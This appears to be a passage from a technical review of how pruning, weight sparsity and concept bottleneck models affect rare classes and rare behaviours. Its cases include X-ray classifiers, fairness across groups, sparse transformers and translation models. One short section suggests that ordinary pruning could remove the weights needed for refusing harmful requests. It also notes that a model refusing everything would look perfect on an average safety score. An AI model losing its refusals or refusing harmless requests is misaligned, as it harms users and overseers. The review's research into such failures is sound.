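Part of this pattern may come from using average precision as the measure. A classifier that guesses at random has an average precision about equal to the disease's frequency, so common diseases have a higher floor. Suppose one disease appears in 20% of X-rays and has a score of 0.40, while another appears in 0.1% and has a score of 0.10. To lose a fifth of its score, the common disease must lose 40% of its margin over guessing, but the rare one only about 20%. If pruning damaged both equally, the rare disease would therefore seem to be forgotten earlier. The floor matters most at 95% pruning, where some classifiers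 may be close to guessing. It probably doesn't explain a correlation as high as 0.93, but measuring scores from the floor would give stronger evidence that rare diseases are forgotten earlier.

Frequency was not the only influence. Holste and colleagues plotted each disease's relative loss against the amount of pruning and measured how far apart the curves for two diseases were. In the smaller collection, diseases with very different frequencies tended to have very different curves, but less so if they often occurred in the same patients. Their fitted equation for the distance between two curves is

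$$\text{distance}=0.27+0.21\,D-0.05\,C-0.31\,D\,C$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the logarithms of the two frequencies, and $C$ is the fourth root of the diseases' overlap (the X-rays that show both, divided by those that show either). The last term means that overlap matters most when the frequencies are far apart. For example, one would expect a distance of about 0.58 between emphysema (damage to the air sacs of the lungs) and pneumomediastinum (air in the central chest) from their frequencies alone, but the two often occur together, and the actual distance was 0.18. A rare disease might be safer from pruning if the network recognizes it partly by features that it also uses for a common one. Sharing features raises $p$ in the inequality for keeping a parameter, where $p$ is the fraction of examples on which those weights are useful. But the equation doesn't establish that sharing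 protects rare diseases, because two curves can also be close if the network does badly on both diseases.

The individual X-rays most affected by pruning show the same pattern. Holste and colleagues picked out the 5% of test images on which the unpruned and 90% pruned networks ranked the diseases most differently. The five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times more common among these images than among the rest, and images with at least four diseases were 3.2 times more common.

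Six radiologists then looked at 240 X-rays, half of them from the affected 5%, and found no clear difference between the halves. They fully agreed with the label on 55% of the affected images and 57.5% of the others. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated image quality at 3.6 and 3.8 respectively, and difficulty of diagnosis at 2.5 and 2.05. The paper's abstract presents these differences as a finding, but none was statistically significant. With 120 images in each half, the rates of agreement would have had to differ by about 13 points to be significant. The low agreement in both halves may matter more, because it means many of the study's scores compare the network with a label that a specialist would dispute. A single label can also cover several subtypes of a disease, so the counts by class can't show whether pruning affects some subtypes more than others.

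### Competing explanations

Rare classes usually have lower recall than common ones before pruning, so it is hard to tell whether pruning hurts them because they are rare or because the network was already bad at recognizing them. *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* reports that heavy pruning widened differences in recall even between classes of equal size, which supports the second explanation. Light pruning generally narrowed these differences, and heavy pruning widened them more in smaller networks than in larger ones.

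"Widening" here refers to the paper's relative measure, which can rise even when the gap in percentage points stays the same. In the paper's example, accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, while recall falls from 90% to 70% in one class and from 70% to 50% in the other. The gap between the classes stays at 20 points, but each class's distance from average accuracy grows from an eighth of that accuracy to a sixth. Measured by additional missed cases, the two classes lost equally.

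Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, tried to separate the effect of a class's rarity from that of its low initial accuracy. The study pruned image classifiers of four architectures on eight datasets by several methods, producing 120,906 pruned networks and almost a million measurements of accuracy on individual classes. A regression then predicted these accuracies from factors including the amount of pruning, the class's accuracy before pruning, its share of the training data and the complexity of its images, measured as the entropy of their pixel values. This entropy is low for a plain image and high for one with many different shades. Among classes with the same accuracy before pruning, the rarer and more complex ones had significantly lower accuracy afterwards.

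This is useful evidence that rarity has an effect of its own, but it is less decisive than one might expect from a million measurements. Many of them come from the same networks at successive stages of pruning, so they aren't independent. Several of the datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, have classes of equal or nearly equal size, so they provide little evidence about rarity. Paganini also notes that a linear model doesn't fully suit accuracy, which can't go below 0% or above 100%, and that the experiments didn't vary training choices such as the learning rate.

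A second experiment in the same paper shows that even labelled groups can be too coarse to reveal where pruning reduces accuracy most. Pruning 98.6% of the weights from a handwritten-digit classifier lowered its average accuracy from about 97% to 78%. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for digits written by high-school students and by employees of the US standards agency, but for one writer it fell from 100% to 47.7%. Slanted handwriting was among the factors associated with larger drops in accuracy.

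Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical reason why group size might matter. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $\bar\theta$ the weights after pruning, and $R(a)$ the resulting rise in the average loss of group $a$. If pruning changes the weights only slightly, then approximately

$$R(a)\;\le\;\|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\|\;+\;\tfrac12\,\kappa_a\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^2$$

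The distance $\|\bar\theta-\theta\|$ is the same for every group and grows as pruning removes more weights. The gradient norm $\|g_a\|$ measures how steeply the group's loss slopes at the trained weights. The largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian, $\kappa_a$, measures how sharply the loss curves.

A small group tends to have a steeper slope because training stops where the average loss over *all* the data is flat. With two groups, their gradients must therefore cancel once each is multiplied by the group's share of the data. If the groups make up 99% and 1% of the data, the small group's gradient is 99 times as long. (With three groups this needn't be true, since the gradients of the two larger groups could cancel each other and leave the smallest with none.)

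The curvature depends partly on how close a group's predictions are to the cut-off. For a yes/no classifier, one part of the bound on $\kappa_a$ contains $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the predicted probability. This equals 0.25 for a prediction of 50% but about 0.01 for one of 99%, so groups with many uncertain predictions are more exposed to pruning. This might be why the miss rate on CelebA rose by fewer points for blond men than for other blond people. The unpruned networks already misclassified most blond men, and many of those predictions may have been too far from the cut-off for pruning to change them.

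The inequality gives only an upper limit. Because the two gradients cancel, a small weight change that raises one group's loss to first order must lower the other's. The first term therefore predicts a larger *change* for the small group, which could be an improvement. Heavy pruning may also change the weights too much for the approximation to hold.

Tran and colleagues got mixed results on whether pruning widens accuracy gaps between groups. When they pruned a ResNet-18 that classified faces by ethnicity, accuracy held steady or rose for white people, who were 42% of the data, but fell sharply for the group labelled "Others", who were 7%. When they tested a smaller network on age groups, however, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 17.9 points at 30% pruning and 13.4 at 90%. Retraining the heavily pruned network so that every group's loss matched the average reduced the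 gap to 5.0 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

Pruning can also reduce accuracy for a group that is not known to be rare. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed whole layers from the part of a speech recognizer that processes sound. They measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words spoken. Removing two of 32 layers improved the average error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. With eight layers removed, the gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Black speakers were the largest group in the test recordings. They may have been scarce in the training data, but the study doesn't establish this.

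The conclusion again depends on the measure, because the error rate for Black speakers was about twice that for Asian speakers both before pruning and after eight layers were removed. Kolluri and colleagues also trained each version only once. Their statistical test accounts for the choice of recordings but not for differences between training runs, so the small rise after the first two layers were removed is less certain than the much larger rises that followed.

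### Pruning that helps rare classes

In some methods, pruning during training improves accuracy on rare classes. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied contrastive learning in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*. Contrastive learning uses unlabeled images to train a network to give similar internal representations to two versions of the same image and different ones to unrelated images. Researchers then train a simple classifier on those representations to test what the network has learned.

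Liao and colleagues made some classes of standard image datasets much rarer than others and compared training with and without pruning. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the most common fifth of the classes and the rarest fifth.

| Dataset (largest class ÷ smallest) | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning | Gap without pruning | Gap with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
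| CIFAR-10 (100) | 74.2% | 81.3% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 47.1% | 54.9% | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet (256) | 63.2% | 65.1% | 8.5 | 7.2 |

Accuracy rose in every comparison, so the rarest classes almost certainly gained too. But on CIFAR-10 with this degree of imbalance, the gap hardly changed, which suggests that rare and common classes gained about equally.

Unlike ordinary pruning, the method keeps every weight in the final network. At each stage of training, it switches off the smallest neurons while computing the network's output and the loss. It then updates all the weights, including those of the neurons it switched off, and can choose different neurons at the next stage.

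According to the paper's theory, pruning helps rare classes because the neurons that respond to rare features are small. In ordinary contrastive learning, neurons represent common features more strongly than rare ones. Switching off the smallest neurons therefore raises the loss mainly on images with rare features, which gives those images more influence on the next update. In the theory, this lets rare features grow as strong as common ones. The proof covers a much simplified network with one attention layer and assumes that pruning switches off only neurons that represent rare features.

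Liao and colleagues' theory also fits the earlier argument that permanent pruning first removes what rare cases need. Switching small neurons off temporarily helps only because training can then strengthen them, but making a network with few enough connections to read would still require removing weights permanently. Removing them after this kind of training might be safer, since the rare features would no longer be the smallest, but the experiments didn't test that.

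## Language models with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed weights to make models readable, which was not why those image classifiers were pruned. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

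### A fixed budget of weights

The method directly caps the number of non-zero weights (L0), so there is no $\lambda$ to tune. After every training step, it keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The cap tightens gradually over the first half of training. Training still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return, but only if an update makes it large enough to displace another.

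This amounts to magnitude pruning at every step, so rarely useful weights should be at risk because they tend to stay small, as in image classifiers. Under the cap, a connection that helps on one input in a thousand must also displace one that helps more often. The tighter the cap, the more the connection must help on that input, so tightening the cap works like raising $\lambda$ in the inequality $p\Delta>\lambda c$.

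Two details of the design may protect some knowledge of rare cases. Each model has a table, exempt from the cap on non-zero weights, that scores every possible next token given the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries and can store even rare token pairs. Gao and colleagues also let every neuron keep at least four non-zero weights, though they suspect that this preserves some useless neurons.

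### Circuits and their size

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one task. Gao and colleagues describe it as nodes joined by edges. Each node is one neuron, or one channel through which a layer reads, writes or passes on information, and each edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, they search for the smallest set of nodes that can do the task when every other node is fixed at its average activation.

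The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In one model, the circuit that does this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

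Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of edges in a circuit, averaged over the tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token. Allowing fewer non-zero weights in a model of fixed width made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improved both, because training had more places to put the same number of connections. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

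A small circuit can also fail on rare cases that the full model handles. The search for a circuit usually stops at an average task loss of 0.15. A circuit could reach that loss by giving the right answer a probability of nearly 100% on 95% of prompts and only 5% on the rest.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found circuits that failed in a similar way. In one task, the model reads a sentence about two named people and must choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. The full model was right on 89% of such prompts and on 81% of prompts where the genders matched. Of 100 searches, 77 met the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. These circuits presumably picked the pronoun that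 didn't fit the second name. Drori attributes the failure to the search, not the sparse training, but someone who read only such a circuit would be wrong about what the model does on the same-gender prompts left out of the search.

### The missing measurement

None of this shows whether the sparse models themselves are worse on rare cases. Gao and colleagues report average pretraining loss, without separate figures for rare tokens, facts or behaviours. Drori's replication also lacks these figures.

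The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared losses on individual tokens and found that largely the same tokens were hard for a dense model and a sparse one. The two models' losses were about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is mildly reassuring, but a high correlation doesn't rule out a larger increase in loss on rare tokens. If the sparse model's loss on every token were 1.2 times the dense model's, the correlation would be perfect, yet loss would have increased most on the hardest tokens.

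A better test would sort tokens by how often they occur in the training data and compare a sparse and a dense model with the same average loss. Models with equal averages can still differ greatly on rare tokens. If the sparse model's loss were 0.5 higher on the rarest 1% of the text, a loss only about 0.005 lower on the rest would make up for it. An equally small dense model would again serve as the control for size. To test facts and behaviours, researchers could plant invented examples in the training data at known frequencies, from one document in a thousand to one in a million, and find the frequency below which each model fails to learn them.

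The data would matter too. Of the 35 billion tokens of code that Gao and colleagues describe, 10 billion are especially simple and repetitive Python, and Drori used simple stories. Both datasets probably contain a smaller share of rare cases than ordinary text does.

### Later sparse models

In one experiment, sparsity improved accuracy. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next step in short logical proofs. After supervised training, dense models were right 59.2% of the time and models with 90% of their weights set to zero were right 74.4% of the time, averaged over three runs. The advantage shrank to 1.6 points with moderately more varied training data and to 4.4 points with much more varied data. Every proof came from one of nine templates filled with random names,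 so the task has very few rare cases, and limiting the number of nonzero weights can reduce variance without doing much harm. These models were also far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activity instead of weights. In their main model, trained on children's stories, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward part can be active at once. They trained 35 models of different widths and fitted the average loss as

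$$\mathrm{Loss}\approx 1.70\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is proportional to the number of neurons and $K$ is the number allowed to be active. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider brings it back down. The formula describes the average, so it can't tell us whether the extra width restores what was lost on rare inputs.

Their training procedure could also harm rare features directly, because every 1,000 steps it resets any neuron active on fewer than 5 inputs in a million. The resets are meant to make unused neurons useful again, but they would also erase a neuron that detects something occurring once in a million tokens, no matter how well it worked.

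Rare functions may also be harder to interpret in a sparse model. The descriptions of single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* were less reliable for weights whose removal barely changed the average loss. A weight that lowers the loss by 1 on one token in 100,000 has an average effect of 0.00001, a tenth of the paper's threshold for a high-impact weight. Its description could therefore be unreliable even if the weight is vital on those few tokens.

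### Pruned translation models

Models pruned for efficiency offer more direct evidence about rare text. In *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) trained four transformers, each to translate from English into a different language. Each model learned from 200,000 sentence pairs from religious magazines while magnitude pruning gradually removed its weights. One test set contained sentences frequent across the magazines' African-language editions. The other was a random sample of the remaining sentences, so it included more unusual ones. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

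| Language | Frequent: dense | Frequent: 90% pruned | Frequent: 98% pruned | Random: dense | Random: 90% pruned | Random: 98% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 27.4 | 18.3 |
| Igbo | 40.3 | 36.9 | 30.3 | 36.7 | 35.9 | 26.0 |
| Hausa | 37.5 | 36.5 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 25.0 |
| German | 36.1 | 35.0 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 13.8 |

(For Hausa at 90%, the paper's main results give 32.1 on frequent sentences, which is lower than at 95% and probably a misprint. The 36.5 comes from its tuning results.)

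Ahia and colleagues conclude that sparsity disproportionately harms the long tail, with a sharper decline from 90% pruning onward. Their scores support this only at higher pruning levels. At 90%, scores for every language fell by a larger percentage on the frequent sentences than on the random sample. At 98%, scores fell by 26% to 42% on the random sample and 20% to 29% on the frequent sentences, although in BLEU points the drop for Yoruba and German was still slightly larger on the frequent sentences.

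Much of the loss at 98% pruning may come from having few weights, whatever the method used to reduce them. Ahia and colleagues also trained a small dense model with 14 million weights. It too lost a larger share of the full-sized dense model's score on the random sample than on the other test set in all four languages, though the difference in Igbo was tiny. Pruning was the better way to reduce the number of weights. With 90% of its weights removed, the larger model had only 4.6 million left and still outscored the small one on both test sets in every language.

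For German, the researchers also grouped sentences by how typical they were, meaning how common their words were in the training data. On the frequent test set, 90% pruning lowered scores by 2.0 points on the least typical sentences and 0.5 on the most typical. On the random sample, it raised scores by 0.7 points on the least typical sentences and lowered them by 0.6 on the most typical. Ahia and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced memorization, since the dense model scored 62 on the least typical training sentences and the pruned one scored 25. But the gap was even larger on the most typical training sentences, at 79 against 29, so pruning seems to have reduced memorization of every kind of sentence.

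Less memorization helped on unfamiliar kinds of text. When Ahia and colleagues tested the models on text such as software manuals and Wikipedia, those with 90% of their weights removed generally did better than the dense ones. A German model trained on nearly ten times as much data showed no such advantage from pruning on a set of everyday sentences. This fits the idea that pruning helps by reducing variance when data are scarce. It also means that pruning can affect "rare" inputs differently depending on whether they are unusual examples of the training material or come from somewhere else.

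Each language here had its own network and the same amount of data, so none was rare in its training data, and these results don't show what pruning does to a rare language inside a multilingual model. In a shared network, weights that serve only Yoruba would have to compete with weights that serve English or German, and $p$ would be small.

### Rare facts and refusals

Merullo and colleagues' edit to a language model removed facts before more general skills, and pruning by average importance may do the same. Testing whether pruning removes rare facts first would require scoring facts separately by how often they appear in the training data.

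Refusing harmful requests is a rare behaviour with high stakes. According to *Individual Parameters*, Orgad and others found in 2026 that a language model's ability to generate harmful content depends on a compact set of weights that pruning can remove. Pruning that targets those weights could make a model safer. Ordinary pruning doesn't target them, and if refusal also depends on a small set of weights, ordinary pruning could remove the weights needed for refusal instead. If few requests are harmful, this loss would barely change the average score. A safety test therefore has to report the average score, how often the model refuses harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect.

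### From pruned models to sparse training

Results from models pruned after training probably overstate the harm to models trained sparse from the start. A trained dense network spreads its knowledge over many weights, so removing most of them damages whatever depended on them, while a network that is sparse during training can adapt. Ahia and colleagues' experiments are closer to sparse training than pruning without retraining is, because they removed weights gradually and let the remaining weights adjust, much as Gao and colleagues did.

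A network trained to be sparse can adapt to having few non-zero weights, but training still favors dropping rare cases. Pruning and sparse training both keep the largest weights and train on average loss, so a sparse network may never learn something that a pruned network would have learned and then lost. The percentage of zeros is also a poor guide to how much a network can learn, because a very wide network with 99.9% zeros can have more non-zero weights than a narrow one with 90%. The number of non-zero weights left for rare cases probably matters more.

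Extrapolating to refusal is harder because Gao and colleagues' models only predict code and have no refusal behaviour to lose. In preliminary experiments, they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. Training rewards the sparse model for matching the dense one's predictions on average, so it could omit a rare behaviour and still match well. To study such behaviours, Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on text related to deception, refusal or goal-seeking. That would make the behaviour common in the training data and remove most of the pressure to drop it, but researchers would first need to know which behaviour to look for and have enough examples of it.

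## Concept bottleneck models and rare concepts

In most concept bottleneck models, someone has to name every concept the model may use before training begins. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the standard design. A concept network $g$ turns an input $x$, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for a list of named concepts. A final layer or small network $f$ then turns those scores into a label:

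$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The label depends on the photograph only through the concept scores, so a person can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes. Engineers can train the two parts separately, or train them together by minimizing the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. This $\lambda$ sets the weight on concept accuracy, not simplicity. If it is low, the scores can stop matching the concepts they are named after when that improves the label prediction, which researchers call leakage.

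A concept bottleneck model can lose a rare concept when engineers choose the concepts, train the network that predicts them, or limit the final layer to a few concepts per class.

### Drawing up the list

Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which crowdworkers had labelled with 312 attributes such as wing colour. The labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the photographs of crows showed black wings, every crow counted as having black wings. After the vote, they dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had, which left 112.

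This rule can remove very informative attributes, such as a mark that would identify the only species that has it. The vote also mislabels rare cases within a species. If 30% of a species' photographs show females without the males' red crown, the training labels still give those females a red crown. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that differences between sexes and ages make the vote wrong for some birds.

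For a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues dropped 8 of 18 concepts because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. The eight covered cysts, calcium deposits in cartilage and the wearing away of bone. With 21,340 training X-rays, a concept could appear in about 1,000 of them and still be dropped. They explain that the network had too few positive examples to predict these concepts accurately, and that including them made the grading worse. Dropping a rare predictor from a regression is defended in much the same way. But the grading error is an average over all knees, so it can't show how dropping the concepts affected the grades of knees with cysts.

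The bottleneck did little harm to average accuracy. On the X-rays, its typical error was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On the bird photographs, the standard network misclassified 17.5%, the bottleneck model with joint training 19.9%, and the bottleneck model whose final layer was trained after the concept network 24.3%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the shorter list.

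### Recognizing rare concepts

In the filtered bird data, about one concept label in ten is positive, so a network that marked every concept absent would be right on about 90% of labels. Koh and colleagues therefore weighted each concept's positive examples more heavily in the loss, by a factor of about nine on average.

A concept can also be common overall but rare within one class. Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, measure this as coverage, the share of a class's training images that show the concept. Coverage was below 5% for 27% of class–concept pairs in CelebA, 34% in a set of skin lesions and 67% in the bird data. (The bird figure is less alarming than it looks. More than half of all pairs there had no examples, and many must be combinations that don't exist, such as a crow with a red belly.)

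Ahammed and colleagues then trained probes on the networks' internal representations of concepts and scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The quarter of pairs with the highest coverage scored better than the quarter with the lowest, by 0.094 on CelebA, 0.031 on birds and 0.084 on skin lesions. These gaps were at least as large as those in networks trained without concept labels (0.087, 0.030 and 0.051). Part of each gap may be an artefact, because F1 tends to fall as a concept gets rarer, even if the network distinguishes cases with and without it equally well.

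A more direct experiment was reassuring. The researchers deleted the training evidence for selected pairs of bird species and attribute, but left the same attribute labelled in other species. Their own method scored 0.679 on those pairs with all of the evidence and 0.682 with none. Ordinary concept training scored only about 0.017 lower with no evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. A network can apparently learn what a striped wing looks like from other species, but it can't do this for a concept that is rare everywhere, like the cysts.

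Their method pulls the representation of each pair toward an average shared with related pairs. The pair's own examples get the weight

$$\frac{n\,\tau^2}{n\,\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\sigma^2$ is how much the concept varies between images and $\tau^2$ is how much pairs differ from the shared average. If $\sigma^2$ is ten times $\tau^2$, a single example gets a weight of 9% and ten examples get 50%. Yan and Bien's tree of related words pools evidence for the same reason.

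The gain for rare skin findings was small, with the score for the lowest-coverage quarter of pairs rising from 0.562 to 0.573. The gap to the highest-coverage quarter shrank from 0.090 to 0.055, but about two thirds of this narrowing came from a fall in the highest-coverage quarter's score, from 0.652 to 0.628 (calculated from the other figures). Neither change is very certain, because there were only 413 training images.

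### Facial pain in sheep

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, report results for each concept in a task where the rare concepts are the important ones. They classified photographs of sheep as showing no pain (334 images), moderate pain (126) or severe pain (24). Their concepts were eight states of the ears, eyes and nose from a clinical pain scale. The network scored each visible ear, eye and nose, kept the strongest score for each state, and used a linear layer to predict the pain level from those eight scores.

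The measure of success was Cohen's κ, which counts only agreement beyond chance. A model that always answers "no pain" is right 69% of the time but has a κ of zero. The bottleneck model had a κ of 0.524, and an image encoder that offers no explanation had 0.609. A third model, with a κ of 0.578, could use text descriptions of the clinical signs but also had direct access to the image. Its explanations looked convincing but had practically no influence on its predictions, since deleting a description changed the model's output by about 0.0001. The gaps in κ are about the size of the variation between test folds, so it is uncertain how much the bottleneck reduces performance.

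The bottleneck named the right state for 80.1% of 1,941 regions. Always naming the most common state for each type of region would have scored 86.9%. The separate figures look quite different:

| State | Regions | Share of that region type | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear flat | 762 | 87.0% | 97.5% |
| Ear rotated | 80 | 9.1% | 52.5% |
| Ear flipped | 34 | 3.9% | 32.4% |
| Eye open | 629 | 85.8% | 97.5% |
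| Eye partly closed | 104 | 14.2% | 58.7% |
| Nose shallow U | 296 | 89.2% | 24.3% |
| Nose shallow V | 35 | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| Nose extended V | 1 | 0.3% | 0% |

The most common state in each region is the relaxed one, and the rarer states indicate pain. The model's poor average concealed that it found many of these rare states, whereas the usual worry is that a good average conceals failure on rare cases. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán describe the result as giving up a little accuracy on common states to detect rare ones.

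That is right for ears and eyes, but it doesn't explain the low average. The model missed about 35 relaxed ears and eyes and found about 114 that showed pain, so it was more accurate than always giving the same answer (91% against 87% for ears, and 92% against 86% for eyes). The average was low because the model recognized only a quarter of relaxed noses, which are common. Class-balanced sampling during training may also have contributed to the recall on rare states.

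The nose results show that a model can learn the wrong meaning for a very rare concept. An extended V is the most severe nose state, and the data contain only one example. In twelve test photographs, the model assigned this state to six of the eleven noses. All six were relaxed, and in each case the model counted the label as evidence *against* pain. With so few examples, the model had learned to associate the label with some other visual cue that pain-free sheep share. A farmer who read "extended V" in the explanation would take it for a severe sign. Leaving the concept off the list would have been safer.

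Accuracy on the final label can't reveal this kind of failure. When the researchers trained the same bottleneck without labels for individual regions, κ hardly changed (0.528) but concept accuracy fell to 10.9%. When they stopped the network from passing information between regions in another variant, concept accuracy rose to 91.1% and κ fell to 0.446. They suggest that this exchange blurs what each region's score means. But three rounds of exchange instead of one gave a concept accuracy of 91.3%, so I doubt blurring is the whole explanation.

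### A few concepts per class

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer concept bottleneck models avoid it. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes four steps: create a list of concepts and filter out undesired ones, compute the network's internal representation of each training image and a score for each concept, learn a projection from the representations to the concepts, and train a sparse final layer. *VLG-CBM* (2024) takes a similar approach but uses a text-guided object detector to find the concepts in the images.

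The lists can contain thousands of concepts, so the sparse final layer does much of the work of keeping the model readable. As *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes the usual recipe, engineers standardize the concept scores and minimize the classification loss plus

$$\lambda\left[0.99\,\|W\|_1+0.01\cdot\tfrac12\|W\|_2^2\right]$$

where $W$ holds one weight for each pair of concept and class. The penalty is almost entirely L1. The standard solver, which *Take 5* (2023) also uses, produces a series of final layers from very sparse to fairly dense. Engineers choose $\lambda$ to reach a target sparsity. That removes a safeguard, because tuning $\lambda$ for accuracy on held-out data would normally weaken the penalty as more examples of rare classes became available.

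The usual target is the number of effective concepts, a measure from *VLG-CBM* that divides the number of non-zero weights in the final layer by the number of classes. A value of five means the model uses five concepts per class on average, but some classes may use far fewer. If 190 of 200 classes use five concepts each and the ten rarest use none, the measure is still 4.75.

Rare classes are likely to get fewer because the same $\lambda$ applies to every class. Starting from a final layer with no concepts, a concept gains a non-zero weight for a class roughly when

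$$p\,m>\lambda$$

Here $p$ is the class's share of the training images, and $m$ is how far the concept's average score in that class lies from its overall average, in standard deviations. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, the model can use any concept with an $m$ above 0.05 for a diagnosis that makes up 20% of the images. For a diagnosis that makes up 0.5%, the concept needs an $m$ above 2. A class with no concepts has the same score for every image, and for a rare class that score is so low that the model would hardly ever predict it. This problem would not show up on standard test sets such as ImageNet, since $p$ is about the same for all their classes. Reweighting the classes in the loss should remove most of the problem.

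### Editing concepts on Waterbirds

A short list of concepts also lets people edit a model to help rare groups. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a bottleneck model with five concepts per class on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, so the mismatched groups are absent from training. They extracted the concepts with a sparse autoencoder and named them automatically by matching them to English words. They then edited the trained model, either keeping only the concepts that describe birds or removing only those concepts.

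| Test images | Accuracy before editing | With only bird concepts | With no bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 13.8 points. This edit only required a person to pick out the bird concepts, which is easy with about ten to check. Kirichenko and colleagues, by contrast, needed labelled images from the mismatched groups when they retrained a last layer on Waterbirds.

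The edit lowered accuracy by nearly two points on both matched groups, the only kinds of image in the training data. An engineer who tested it on held-out images of those kinds would have rejected it, so the person editing would have to know already that the background is misleading. The limit of five concepts may have made the model rely more on the background before the edit, as an L1 penalty can when a shortcut predicts well. Running the same test with a denser final layer would show whether it did.

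### Right answers from wrong concepts

The edit works only if concepts mean what their names suggest. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) tested this on the bird data with all 312 attributes. They compared concept scores from two models, a network trained on the labels and CLIP, which rates how well an image matches a piece of text. An L0 or L1 penalty then selected which concepts to use for each image. Precision is the share of selected concepts that the bird has according to the labels.

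| Concept scores from | Penalty | Species accuracy | Concepts used per image | Precision | Concept labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L0 | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% | 78.5% |
| Trained network | L0 | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% | 84.8% |
| CLIP | L1 | 68.8% | 8 | 17.5% | 88.2% |
| Trained network | L1 | 77.3% | 18 | 47.4% | 89.6% |

The model that was best at naming species had the least precise concepts. About 43 of the 51 concepts it used for a typical image were wrong, though some of those may be errors in the crowdworkers' labels. The last column, a common measure of concept quality, is nearly useless here. One of the paper's examples, a Brewer's blackbird, has 28 of the 312 attributes, so marking all 312 absent would be right 91% of the time.

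Precision generally rose as the models used fewer concepts, which favours sparsity. But precision doesn't measure what a model leaves out. If a typical bird has about 30 attributes, a model that uses 18 concepts with 47% precision includes eight or nine of them. It could omit every rare attribute without lowering its precision.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a simple reason why wrong concepts can yield right answers. In many recent bottlenecks, the concept scores are a linear function of the image representation $h$, and the label scores are a linear function of the concept scores. Two linear steps amount to one:

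$$W_f\,(W_c\,h)=(W_fW_c)\,h$$

If the list of concepts is long enough, the final layer can recover almost any linear classifier of $h$, whatever the concepts are called. On 100 ImageNet classes, such a bottleneck was over 85% accurate using random strings of letters as concepts. After the researchers added a non-linear step to the concept network, replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

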